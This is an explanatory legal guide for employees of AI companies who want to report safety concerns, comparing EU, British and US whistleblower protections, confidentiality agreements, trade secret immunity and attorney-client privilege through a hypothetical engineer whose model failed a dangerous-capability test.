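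Legal protection is less certain for reports about models that a company has not released. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, according to the text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University. Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether the directive protects reports about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The engineer can describe a breach that is very likely to occur if the company plans to release the model next month without safeguards. But there may be no breach to describe if only the company's own researchers will use the model, however dangerous it is.

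### The company, an authority or the public

Governments must encourage people to report inside the company first, but Article 10 lets them go straight to an authority. New York's law, by contrast, requires whistleblowers to tell a supervisor first or show that doing so would be useless.

Choosing the wrong authority is also less risky than under SB 53. An authority that cannot deal with a report must pass it securely to one that can, and tell the whistleblower it has done so. Authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six months in justified cases.

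Article 15 protects public disclosure only in certain circumstances:

- The whistleblower has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The whistleblower reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- The whistleblower reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is involved in the breach.

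Telling only a manager and then waiting three months does not satisfy the first condition. Koivula and Koch's summary suggests that an internal report alone is enough, but Article 15 also requires a report to an authority. The second condition will probably cause the most argument in AI cases. An engineer would have a better case for going public about a planned release of a model's weights than about a model offered only through the company's servers, because releasing weights is irreversible, whereas the company can withdraw a model it hosts.

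Under Article 21, a whistleblower who meets the directive's conditions does not break a confidentiality duty by disclosing information if they had reasonable grounds to believe this was necessary to reveal the breach. The protection extends to lawsuits over trade secrets, copyright and defamation. The engineer could probably justify sending an authority the failed test result and the company's account of it, but not the model's weights or an unrelated product plan.

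Under the same article, whistleblowers are also not liable for obtaining or accessing the information unless doing so was a crime in itself. The rule protects a whistleblower who opens a test report through their normal account, even if the employer forbids staff to copy such reports. Guessing a colleague's password to reach the report may be a computer crime, which the directive leaves to national criminal law. Under Article 24, no employment contract can waive these rights.

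### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a whistleblowing channel on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) called it the first of its kind in the world, though AIWI is not neutral because it had advised on the channel's policies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can use the channel, write in any EU language and attach documents.

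Whistleblowers submit a report without giving their name, then return to a secure inbox to read and answer the AI Office's questions. This lets investigators ask which version of the model failed, for example, which they could not do with an anonymous letter. AIWI writes that three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. It adds that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

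According to Pingen, the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. An engineer therefore can't count on the tool to stop a release planned for next week.

The AI Office can act on breaches by providers of general-purpose models and on some AI systems that it supervises directly, such as those built by the same company as the underlying model. Exceptions include bank, police and border systems, and national authorities handle most other systems, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* says the AI Office will advise whistleblowers when a report belongs with a national agency.

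Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to correct problems and have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The power to evaluate a model is especially useful to an evaluation engineer, who can tell the AI Office in a report which test to repeat.

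The engineer's concern about a failed dangerous-capability test belongs in the AI Office's whistleblower tool, not its similar-looking complaints tool. The complaints tool requires complainants to identify themselves and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers.

People outside the EU can also use the whistleblower tool, but AIWI warns that a California-based employee would not get EU protection against retaliation. The tool offers the engineer in California an expert recipient and anonymity, but American law still determines whether the report is a protected disclosure.

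### National channels and what remains unsettled

Each member state also has its own authorities for whistleblowers. Koivula and Koch list Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, Germany's Federal Office of Justice and Belgium's Federal Ombudsman, among others. Not all national authorities accept anonymous reports, since the directive lets each country decide. The directive still protects people who report anonymously but are later identified and suffer retaliation.

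The largest legal uncertainty is whether national laws have been updated to reflect Article 87. Governments must write a directive's requirements into national law, and an employee normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country's whistleblower law copied the directive's original list of subjects and has not been amended to add the AI Act, the employer could argue that the law does not cover the report. The employee could reply that Article 87 is part of the AI Act, which is a regulation and so applies without national legislation. By December 2026, Article 87 had been in force for only four months, so courts had had little time to settle the question. Koivula and Koch also cite a 2024 Commission report that found several countries' laws deficient in implementing the older parts of the directive, both in the subjects they covered and in their protection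 against retaliation.

Koivula and Koch also expected reports to national authorities to be better protected than direct reports to an EU body. Article 6(4) of the directive seems to address this concern, because it protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities. But that protection depends on the national law that puts the article into effect, so the engineer should ask a local lawyer before choosing the AI Office over a national channel.

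It is also uncertain how much the authorities will do. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Member states were even slower to prepare. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for supervising AI products, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The same article quotes Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complaining that the EU learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. His complaint supports having the whistleblower tool, but a small office still has to read and act on the reports it receives.

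### The engineer in Dublin

Suppose the engineer does the same job in the company's Dublin office, and the company sells the model in the EU. Koivula and Koch explain that people based in the EU are protected even if a non-EU contract governs their job, so an employment contract written in California should not remove the engineer's protection.

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act has no general ban on false public statements, so in version A the engineer has to connect the false safety report to a duty under the Act. One option is Article 55, because a company that records a failed test as a pass has not properly documented its testing and is unlikely to have mitigated a risk that it denies. The company's answers to the AI Office may provide a better connection. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its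 first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the company repeated the false result in its reply, the engineer has a much simpler breach to report, and the AI Office is the obvious place to report it.

In version B, the engineer can argue that releasing the model without adequate safeguards breaks the duty to mitigate systemic risk. If that fails, the engineer can turn to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, which goes further than the directive. It protects reports that the health or safety of any individual is likely to be endangered, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. It also covers failures to comply with legal obligations in general, so gaps in the directive's list of subjects matter less in Ireland. The Act excludes wrongdoing that it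 is the worker's job to detect, unless the employer itself is responsible, so the "duty speech" argument should fail here.

Koivula and Koch noted in 2025 that Ireland had not yet named a specialist recipient for AI concerns. The engineer should check whether that has changed, but can report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner either way.

### The British grounds

Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive and still relies on its own older law, sections 43A to 43L of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which apply in England, Wales and Scotland. These sections protect workers, including agency staff and some contractors. Unlike the directive, they generally do not cover job applicants or self-employed people who run their own businesses.

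The subjects that qualify under section 43B include crimes, breaches of any legal obligation, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage and the deliberate concealment of any of these. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of them and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

The health and safety ground makes British law much more useful than California's for version B, because one person in danger is enough and nobody has to have broken a law. However, unless the danger already exists, it must be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. If the same reading applied to danger, the engineer would have to believe that the model will probably expose people to danger, but not that someone will probably release a pathogen.

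A disclosure must also contain information. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal required enough specific factual content to show one of the listed problems. "This model is unsafe" would probably not meet that test, but "The model gave working instructions in 14 of 20 trials, and the company is releasing it on Monday with the same safeguards" probably would.

Section 43B applies wherever the problem occurs and whichever country's law applies to it, so a worker in London can rely on a breach of California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

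### The British ladder of recipients

The Act then sets conditions for each recipient:

| Recipient | What the worker must show, besides a qualifying concern |
|---|---|
| The employer, or someone else responsible for the problem (section 43C) | Nothing more |
| A legal adviser (43D) | That the worker was seeking legal advice |
| A prescribed person, meaning a body or official that the government has listed for that subject (43F) | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and that the subject is one for which the recipient is listed |
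| Anyone else, including a journalist (43G) | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no aim of personal gain, a disclosure that was reasonable in all the circumstances, and one of three preconditions |
| Anyone else, if the problem is exceptionally serious (43H) | The same as under 43G, but without the preconditions |

Section 43E adds government ministers, but only for workers whose employers a minister appointed, so it does not help at an AI company.

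A worker can meet a precondition under section 43G in three ways. The worker may have already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing, or may reasonably believe that telling them would lead to punishment. The third way applies when no prescribed person exists for the subject and the worker reasonably believes that the employer would probably conceal or destroy the evidence. To judge whether the disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal considers who received it, how serious the problem is and what the employer had already done about it.

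A whistleblower who discloses a catastrophic AI risk under section 43H, the seemingly natural route, may turn out to be unprotected, because the problem must actually be exceptionally serious. A reasonable belief that it is will not be enough. A tribunal would decide this months or years later, perhaps after hearing the company's experts say that the danger was small.

Since 2013, workers have not had to act in good faith to be protected, although a tribunal can reduce their compensation by up to 25% if they did not. An engineer who is angry with a manager can still be protected, but might receive less money.

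### No obvious prescribed person for AI safety

The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has the most relevant expertise of any government body, but it was not on the list of prescribed persons as amended up to 2025. No entry on that list covered frontier AI as a subject. The government changes the list often, so the engineer should check the current version online.

Some listed bodies cover some AI concerns. The Information Commissioner takes reports about personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, takes reports about online safety. The Health and Safety Executive's entry includes dangers to the public from people's work. Read broadly, that could cover a model released by a company's staff, though the executive is a workplace regulator and may not know how to handle the report. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, but only for subjects that appear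 elsewhere in the list.

A disclosure to the AI Security Institute would therefore have to meet the conditions of section 43G, which also governs disclosures to newspapers. The engineer could justify it much more easily than a disclosure to a newspaper, because the recipient's identity is a factor and the institute can assess the danger without publishing it. Ministers could remove this problem by adding the institute to the list by order, without a new Act of Parliament.

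Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the subjects covered by whistleblower protection from April 2026, but contained nothing specific to AI. Members of Parliament and peers have repeatedly proposed bills to create an independent Office of the Whistleblower, which would set standards and support people who report concerns, but successive governments did not take them up.

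### The engineer in London

In version A, the engineer in London has several grounds. The false report may break SB 53, which counts as a legal obligation even though it is a Californian law. If the failed test shows a danger to people, the report may also count as deliberately concealing that danger. The engineer can tell a manager and be protected without showing anything further.

In version B, the engineer can rely on the danger itself. A failed bioweapons test qualifies if the engineer reasonably believes that the release is likely to endanger someone, and so does a failed cyberattack test if the likely targets include places such as hospitals. A cyberattack that would only cost companies money is not a danger to health or safety, so the engineer would need to find a legal obligation that the release breaks.

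If the manager does not act on the internal report, the engineer has already met one of section 43G's preconditions for approaching the AI Security Institute, provided the two disclosures contain substantially the same information. In version A, an email to the manager that gave only the test result might not be enough, because the engineer would later also be telling the institute that the published report is false. It is safer to put both facts in the internal report. The same applies to a report to the European AI Office, which is not a prescribed person in Britain, even if the company has broken the AI Act.

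## What confidentiality agreements and trade secret law allow

Whistleblower statutes mainly limit how an employer may punish a disclosure. The employer may also claim that the disclosure broke a contract or revealed a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Some laws override these claims, but only for disclosures to certain recipients about certain subjects, so the engineer needs to know what they have signed before choosing whom to tell.

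### The papers to read first

The engineer should collect these documents, if they exist:

- **The employment contract.** It may bring in company policies by reference, choose which state's law applies, or require private arbitration instead of a court case.
- **The confidentiality agreement.** Technology companies often call it a "proprietary information" or "inventions" agreement. The parts to find are the definition of confidential information and any exception for reports to the government.
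- **The equity terms.** These include the share or option agreement and the company plan behind it. The engineer should look for any power to cancel vested equity, meaning equity the employee has already earned, or to block its sale.
- **The separation agreement, if the company has offered one.** California employers must tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer about it, and give them at least five business days to do so.
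- **Any undertaking about a security clearance or export controls.** Different rules apply here, and the engineer should see a specialist lawyer before telling anyone else.

California employers must, on request, give employees a copy of anything they signed to get or keep the job. A sudden request may attract attention, though, so the engineer should first check their own files. (Copying other company documents raises separate problems.)

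SB 53 also requires frontier developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice every year. An engineer who has received an individual notice has some evidence that the company considers them covered.

### Non-disclosure and non-disparagement

An engineer who tells an outsider that the company's model failed a test may break a non-disclosure agreement. Calling the company reckless online may break a non-disparagement agreement, even if the engineer relies only on the company's published reports. Employees usually sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join. Companies often ask them to sign a non-disparagement agreement when they leave, and can make severance pay or equity depend on it.

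### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years. He announced his resignation on the online forum LessWrong in April 2024 and confirmed there on 11 May that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The refusal put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. It left him free to criticise the company, which he said was his reason for refusing, but he was "still under confidentiality obligations" from when he joined and so could not reveal its secrets.

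On 17 May, the reporter Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Employees who signed could never criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity. The practice appears to date from 2017, and the secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders had not heard of it.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", as Business Insider reported. He also claimed not to have known about the threat to equity. Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on this claim. According to Gizmodo, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving the company this power over equity, though his signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Some of the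 papers were incorporation documents, which few employees would think to check before leaving.

OpenAI told current and former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from the standard papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, but only five have publicly confirmed their release. Others may have been released without announcing it. Anyone who signed should still check that they have the release in writing.

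The agreements also led lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers to submit a complaint to the SEC in June 2024 and write to its chair on 1 July, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected to the secrecy of the agreements and to a waiver of the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

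The whistleblowers' lawyer told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not find out whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed the agreements, how often staff had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the SEC had investigated the company. AIWI reports that nobody has publicly disclosed any SEC action on the complaint. OpenAI therefore backed down under public pressure, and no known ruling has found its agreements unlawful. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promises left other AI companies free to propose similar contracts.

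Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. As of January 2026, Anthropic was the only company with full marks in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for stating that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored zero. The scores are based on public statements, so employees still need to read their own contracts.

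### SEC Rule 21F-17

No contract may stop an employee from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. Rule 21F-17, reproduced in the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anything that would hinder someone from telling SEC staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law. A company breaks the rule by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such communications. The rule makes an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client, so the engineer should get advice before passing on anything the company's lawyers wrote.

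The rule applies to any "person", which includes private companies. The SEC (2023) announced a $225,000 penalty against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company whose separation agreements made some departing employees give up whistleblower awards. A federal court in New York rejected the argument that the SEC exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any person, according to The National Law Review.

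Past cases show which clauses the engineer should look for. The investment firm D. E. Shaw made new employees agree not to volunteer confidential information to government agencies, according to *SEC*, a blog post by the law firm Alto Litigation. It also refused to pay departing employees until they stated that they had not complained to an agency. GQG, another investment firm, let job candidates answer requests from the SEC but required them to notify the firm, as JD Supra's *SEC Settles Seven Whistleblower Protection Actions* explains. They could not answer if their own voluntary disclosure had prompted the request.

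A clause can break the rule even if the company never enforces it. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 departing employees had signed agreements that let them take part in government investigations but not collect an award. The SEC found a violation even though it knew of no attempt to enforce the clause and of nobody who had kept quiet because of it. Foot Locker paid $148,000 without admitting the findings.

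Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), a law-firm analysis, notes that all these cases ended in settlements. No court has yet decided whether the disputed wording impedes whistleblowers. That leaves some doubt about clauses that only waive an award, but much less about clauses that forbid talking to the SEC, because the rule directly addresses them.

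In version A, an engineer who thinks the false safety report misled investors can therefore tell SEC staff about the failed test despite a non-disclosure agreement. The rule does not cover reports to California's Attorney General or to a newspaper. It rarely helps in version B, where there is probably no securities violation to report.

### California's limits on gag clauses

SB 53 protects reports to more of the people the engineer might want to tell. It added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code (reproduced on FindLaw). Under that section, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the recipients the act recognises, such as the Attorney General.

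A frontier developer also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute. This fills a possible gap in section 1102.5, which forbids rules and policies that prevent whistleblowing but does not mention contracts.

Other California laws protect employees whether or not they work on safety. Government Code section 12964.5 bars separation agreements from prohibiting the disclosure of "information about unlawful acts in the workplace", which includes harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. The engineer in version A could argue that this covers writing a false safety report, though a company might reply that misleading the public is not an act "in the workplace". Labor Code section 232.5 (2023) stops employers from banning disclosures about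 working conditions, but it does not permit employees to disclose trade secrets. It would help someone who wants to discuss understaffing on the safety team more than someone with a confidential test result.

Outside these limits, a confidentiality agreement may still be enforceable. LawAI explains that American law usually lets adults sign away their rights unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an agreement against a genuine whistleblower for that reason, but the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even if the company would lose. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make any waiver of its protections unenforceable. Britain already has a general rule of this kind in section 43J of the Employment Rights Act, which voids any agreement to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure.

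### The trade secret immunity

A company can sue over a trade secret without relying on a contract, and taking or disclosing one can be a crime. The federal offence of trade secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. An honest safety report does not fit these requirements well, so a civil lawsuit is the more likely threat. The company might argue that the test result, the prompts or the testing method is a trade secret, and it is safer to plan as if a court would agree.

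Since 2016, section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter has given some whistleblowers immunity from these claims under both federal and state trade secret law. For a disclosure made outside court, the engineer must meet three conditions.

A private email to an investigator can count as a disclosure made in confidence, but testimony at a public hearing or a post that tags a regulator cannot. The engineer should mark the report as confidential and ask how the investigator's office handles public-records requests.

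This immunity covers disclosures to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official. The disclosure may be direct or indirect, so a lawyer can pass it on to an official. Officials of the European AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute do not qualify. An engineer in California who sends trade secrets through the AI Office's whistleblower tool would therefore not have this immunity, even though the tool accepts reports from anywhere. An adviser at a support organisation qualifies only if they are a lawyer.

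**The disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.** The engineer does not have to prove the violation, but reporting or investigating it must be the only purpose. If the engineer gives a lawyer the test results partly to show them to a future employer, or to bargain for more severance, the company could argue that the immunity does not apply.

A separate rule lets people include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal, which the public cannot read. Someone who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, on similar terms.

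Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements made or updated since May 2016, or refer in those agreements to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. If the notice is missing, the immunity still applies, and the employer cannot recover its legal fees or punitive-style damages from that employee in a federal trade secret lawsuit.

The immunity does not prevent the company from suing. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had given company documents to his lawyer and argued that he was immune. A federal court in Massachusetts let the company's claim continue because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether he was.

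The immunity also covers only liability under trade secret law. The company could still sue the engineer for breach of contract, and the engineer would then have to rely on one of the limits on gag clauses or on a public-policy defence. The immunity doesn't excuse other unlawful acts either, such as breaking into a restricted folder to get the test results.

### Applying the immunity to versions A and B

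In version A, the engineer can tell California's Attorney General in confidence that the model failed the test and that the published report claims it passed. The immunity should apply because the suspected violation is a false statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53. The engineer should still leave out technical details that the investigator does not need, because Section 1102.5 has an exception for employers' actions against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and the company might try to use it. The engineer can give the date of the test, the result and the false sentence without explaining how the test works.

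Version B is harder, even when SB 53 protects the engineer's report of danger. SB 53 bars the company from using a contract to block that report and from retaliating against the engineer for making it. But the federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and a dangerous release may not break the law. The engineer could reasonably argue that a trade secret lawsuit would itself be unlawful retaliation under SB 53, but that argument offers less certain protection than an express immunity. Again, the safest report describes the danger without revealing the prompts or the method.

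Even in version B, the engineer can probably ask a lawyer whether the release breaks the company's own safety framework, and therefore the law. That is a way of investigating a suspected violation, so the immunity should apply even if the lawyer concludes that there was none. But if the engineer already knows the release is lawful and only wants help publicising the danger, the immunity is unlikely to cover any trade secrets they share.

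Neither version gives the engineer immunity for telling a journalist a trade secret, and the company might argue that the failed result is a trade secret. The word "indirectly" is unlikely to help, because a newspaper story that officials happen to read is not a disclosure made in confidence. The engineer could discuss public information with a journalist without revealing a trade secret, although a non-disparagement agreement might still be a problem.

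Someone who tests the model for an external evaluator has the same immunity as the engineer, because the immunity protects any "individual", not only employees. In version A, the tester could take the failed result to the Attorney General without trade secret liability, but would not have SB 53's protection against retaliation. The evaluator organisation is not an individual, so if it made the report in its own name, the developer could still try to sue it over the trade secret. The developer could also respond by ending the organisation's access to its models. The tester should also read the contract between the two organisations, since it may contain confidentiality terms that the tester never signed personally.

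### Classified and export-controlled information

Some AI companies do defence work. AIWI, for example, mentions a $200 million Pentagon contract at Anthropic. Employees on such projects may handle classified information, which Section 1833(b) does not permit them to disclose. Sharing it with someone who is not authorised to receive it can be a crime, even if that person is the employee's own lawyer.

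The first step is therefore to find a lawyer who handles national security cases, because the usual advice to see any good employment lawyer could do harm here. In the first conversation, the employee should say only that the concern involves classified work, without describing the contents. The lawyer can explain which officials may receive the information, such as an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing within a government agency, or certain congressional committees.

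Export controls can apply to information that is not classified. US rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export, even if both people are in the United States. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. Sending controlled technical details to a lawyer in London, the European AI Office or a reporter on a work visa might require a licence.

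The engineer may not know whether the test files contain export-controlled information. Transcripts from a bioweapons test might include restricted technical information about pathogens, and circulating them would be dangerous even if they didn't. The engineer can first tell an export-control lawyer what kind of test it was and who might need to see the results, and hold back the transcripts until the lawyer has worked out who may receive them.

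## Getting legal advice before acting

An engineer who is worried about a release should see a lawyer before complaining about it, even to a manager, because the first complaint can determine which laws apply. For example, SB 53's protection for reports of danger may not cover a message to a colleague in marketing. Dodd-Frank's protection does not cover a complaint made only inside the company, so a lawyer may suggest writing to the SEC first. A lawyer can also help turn "This release is reckless" into a statement of which test the model failed and which rule the release may break. The engineer should still report the test result in the usual way without delay.

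Many whistleblowers regret waiting to speak to a lawyer, according to *Security & Trust*, an advice page from Whistleblower Aid, an American non-profit that represents whistleblowers. AIWI adds that the employer may already have violated the employee's rights, which the employee may not notice without legal advice.

### How attorney-client privilege works

Privilege lets a client refuse to reveal what they and their lawyer said to each other, and stop the lawyer from revealing it. A communication is privileged only if it is between client and lawyer, confidential, and made for the purpose of legal advice. A federal judge in New York recently applied this test in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). California's Evidence Code has similar requirements and treats people as clients once they consult a lawyer for advice, so the engineer's first conversation can be privileged even if they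 never hire or pay the lawyer.

Attorney-client privilege protects a conversation with a lawyer, but not the facts discussed in it. If the company sues, its lawyers can ask the engineer under oath whether the model failed the test, but not what the engineer told a lawyer about it. An existing test report also does not become privileged just because the engineer gives it to a lawyer.

The engineer can lose the privilege by sharing what was said, for example by forwarding the lawyer's email to a teammate. Two engineers who hire the same lawyer can usually meet the lawyer together without losing the privilege, but if they later sue each other, neither can use it to keep those conversations out of the case. The privilege also doesn't apply when a client wants help committing a crime or fraud, such as stealing the model's weights.

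Using the employer's equipment to contact a lawyer is an easier mistake to make. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Company* (2011), a California appeal court decided that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged because she had sent them from a work computer and the company had warned staff that it might read their messages. The court compared this to talking loudly to a lawyer in the employer's conference room with the door open. Psst, a non-profit that advises technology workers, says a workplace app on a personal phone can also let the employer monitor the phone.

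Conversations with a chatbot are not privileged either, at least in Rakoff's view. Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with fraud, had used Anthropic's Claude to write up possible defences and later gave the results to his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents from his home. Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to others. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Heppner also gave up any privilege in information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude. Rakoff suggested that the answer might be different if a lawyer had told him to use the chatbot. The ruling does not bind California's courts, but the engineer has little reason to test whether they agree with it.

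In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, Halgand-Mishra (2026), director of The Signals Network, another support organisation, says that several whistleblowers recently found it because ChatGPT recommended it. Asking a chatbot to name an organisation is fairly harmless, but she worries about how much else they told it.

### The company's lawyers act for the company

If the engineer raises the concern internally, a company lawyer may ask for a meeting. That lawyer represents the company, however friendly they are. They may truthfully say that the conversation is privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company.

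In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court decided that a company's privilege can cover what its employees tell its lawyers in an internal investigation, even if those employees are not senior managers. Because the privilege is the company's, the company can choose to give the engineer's statements to a regulator, or use them to defend itself if the engineer sues, and the engineer can't stop it. Careful company lawyers explain this at the start of an interview, which is called an *Upjohn* warning. If nobody gives the warning, the engineer should ask, "Do you represent me?" The answer will almost certainly be no, even from an outside law firm that the company hires to investigate.

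Refusing to take part in an investigation can be grounds for discipline, so it is usually better to ask for time to consult one's own lawyer first. The company's privilege does not stop the engineer from reporting the failed test to a recipient the law recognises, but the engineer should get advice before repeating what the company's lawyers said about the test.

### Where to find a lawyer

Private whistleblower lawyers handle everything from a first consultation to a lawsuit. They can also report to the SEC without naming the client, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*. Anonymous whistleblowers must have a lawyer to be eligible for an award, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Awards and Protections*. SB 53 has made out of date Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's advice to AI staff that no AI-specific whistleblower law exists, so it is worth asking any lawyer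 whether they know that act. Encode points to the National Whistleblower Center, which makes free referrals to private lawyers.

Several non-profits also provide or arrange advice. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) focuses on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. Psst and The Signals Network have many clients in the technology industry. Whistleblower Aid represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research, and the Government Accountability Project has represented more than 8,000 whistleblowers. In Europe, Protect advises on about 3,000 British cases a year, and Whistleblower-Netzwerk is Germany's largest whistleblower support organisation, according to AIWI.

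| Source of help | What it provides | Whom it serves | Are talks privileged? | Cost to the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawyers | Advice, reports to agencies, lawsuits | Anyone whose case the firm accepts | Yes | A share of any award; often hourly fees in retaliation cases |
| LASST | Legal advice; grants for legal costs | AI insiders and their supporters with legal issues in the US | Yes | Free |
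| Psst | Legal advice, an encrypted deposit system, media and security help | Mainly technology and government workers | Yes, when the person is seeking legal advice | Free |
| The Signals Network | Legal representation, grants, media, safety and psychological help | Whistleblowers in the US and abroad | Yes, for clients seeking legal advice | Free |
| Whistleblower Aid | Legal representation, secure devices, help after losing a job | Government and private-sector workers, mainly in the US | Yes | Free unless it recovers an award |
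| Government Accountability Project | Legal representation | Government and corporate whistleblowers in the US | Yes, when its lawyers advise | Reduced rates; free for some unemployed clients |
| Protect | Legal and strategic advice, referrals | Workers in Britain | Confidential; ask about privilege | Free |
| Whistleblower-Netzwerk | Legal advice, psychological support | Corporate whistleblowers in Germany | Ask first | Free |

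The Signals Network represents someone only once it has confirmed this in writing and the person has signed a retainer agreement, according to its *How we support whistleblowers*. A privileged conversation alone does not mean that it has taken the case. It treats conversations that aren't about legal advice as confidential but not privileged, so practising with its media staff for a newspaper interview might not be privileged.

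Whistleblower Aid accepts an unsigned first message but, unlike LASST, Psst and The Signals Network, has to verify a person's identity before it gives any legal advice.

None of these groups can support everyone who contacts them. The Signals Network received 151 requests in 2024, supported 40 whistleblowers and gave money to 13 of them, according to its *EPIC Support to Whistleblowers* (2025). The next year, the number of people contacting it rose by 268%, while the number it supported almost doubled, Halgand-Mishra writes. If both increases are measured from the 2024 totals, the share it supported fell from about a quarter to about one in seven. The Government Accountability Project stresses that a refusal does not mean a case lacks merit.

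It is unclear whether LASST's defence fund is still open. AIWI lists it, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry from April 2026, gives its status as inactive. On a donation site, LASST also describes its work without mentioning the fund. The engineer should check with LASST before relying on a grant.

### Psst in California

Two of AIWI's pages seem inconsistent about whether Psst can give privileged advice in California. In its directory, AIWI says Psst offers privileged consultations "(barred in California)", which sounds as if the state forbids them, but in its list of defence funds, it marks Psst's conversations as privileged without exception.

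The word "barred" can be confusing because American lawyers sometimes use it to mean licensed to practise. Psst's *About Us* describes its co-founder Jennifer Gibson as "California barred" and its staff attorney as licensed in Washington, D.C. and New York. AIWI's profile, *Psst*, lists the same three places under "Barred In". Psst can therefore give privileged advice to an engineer in California. California's Evidence Code also extends the privilege to lawyers licensed in other states and countries, so a conversation with the staff attorney could be privileged too. Anyone can look up a California lawyer's licence on the State Bar's website.

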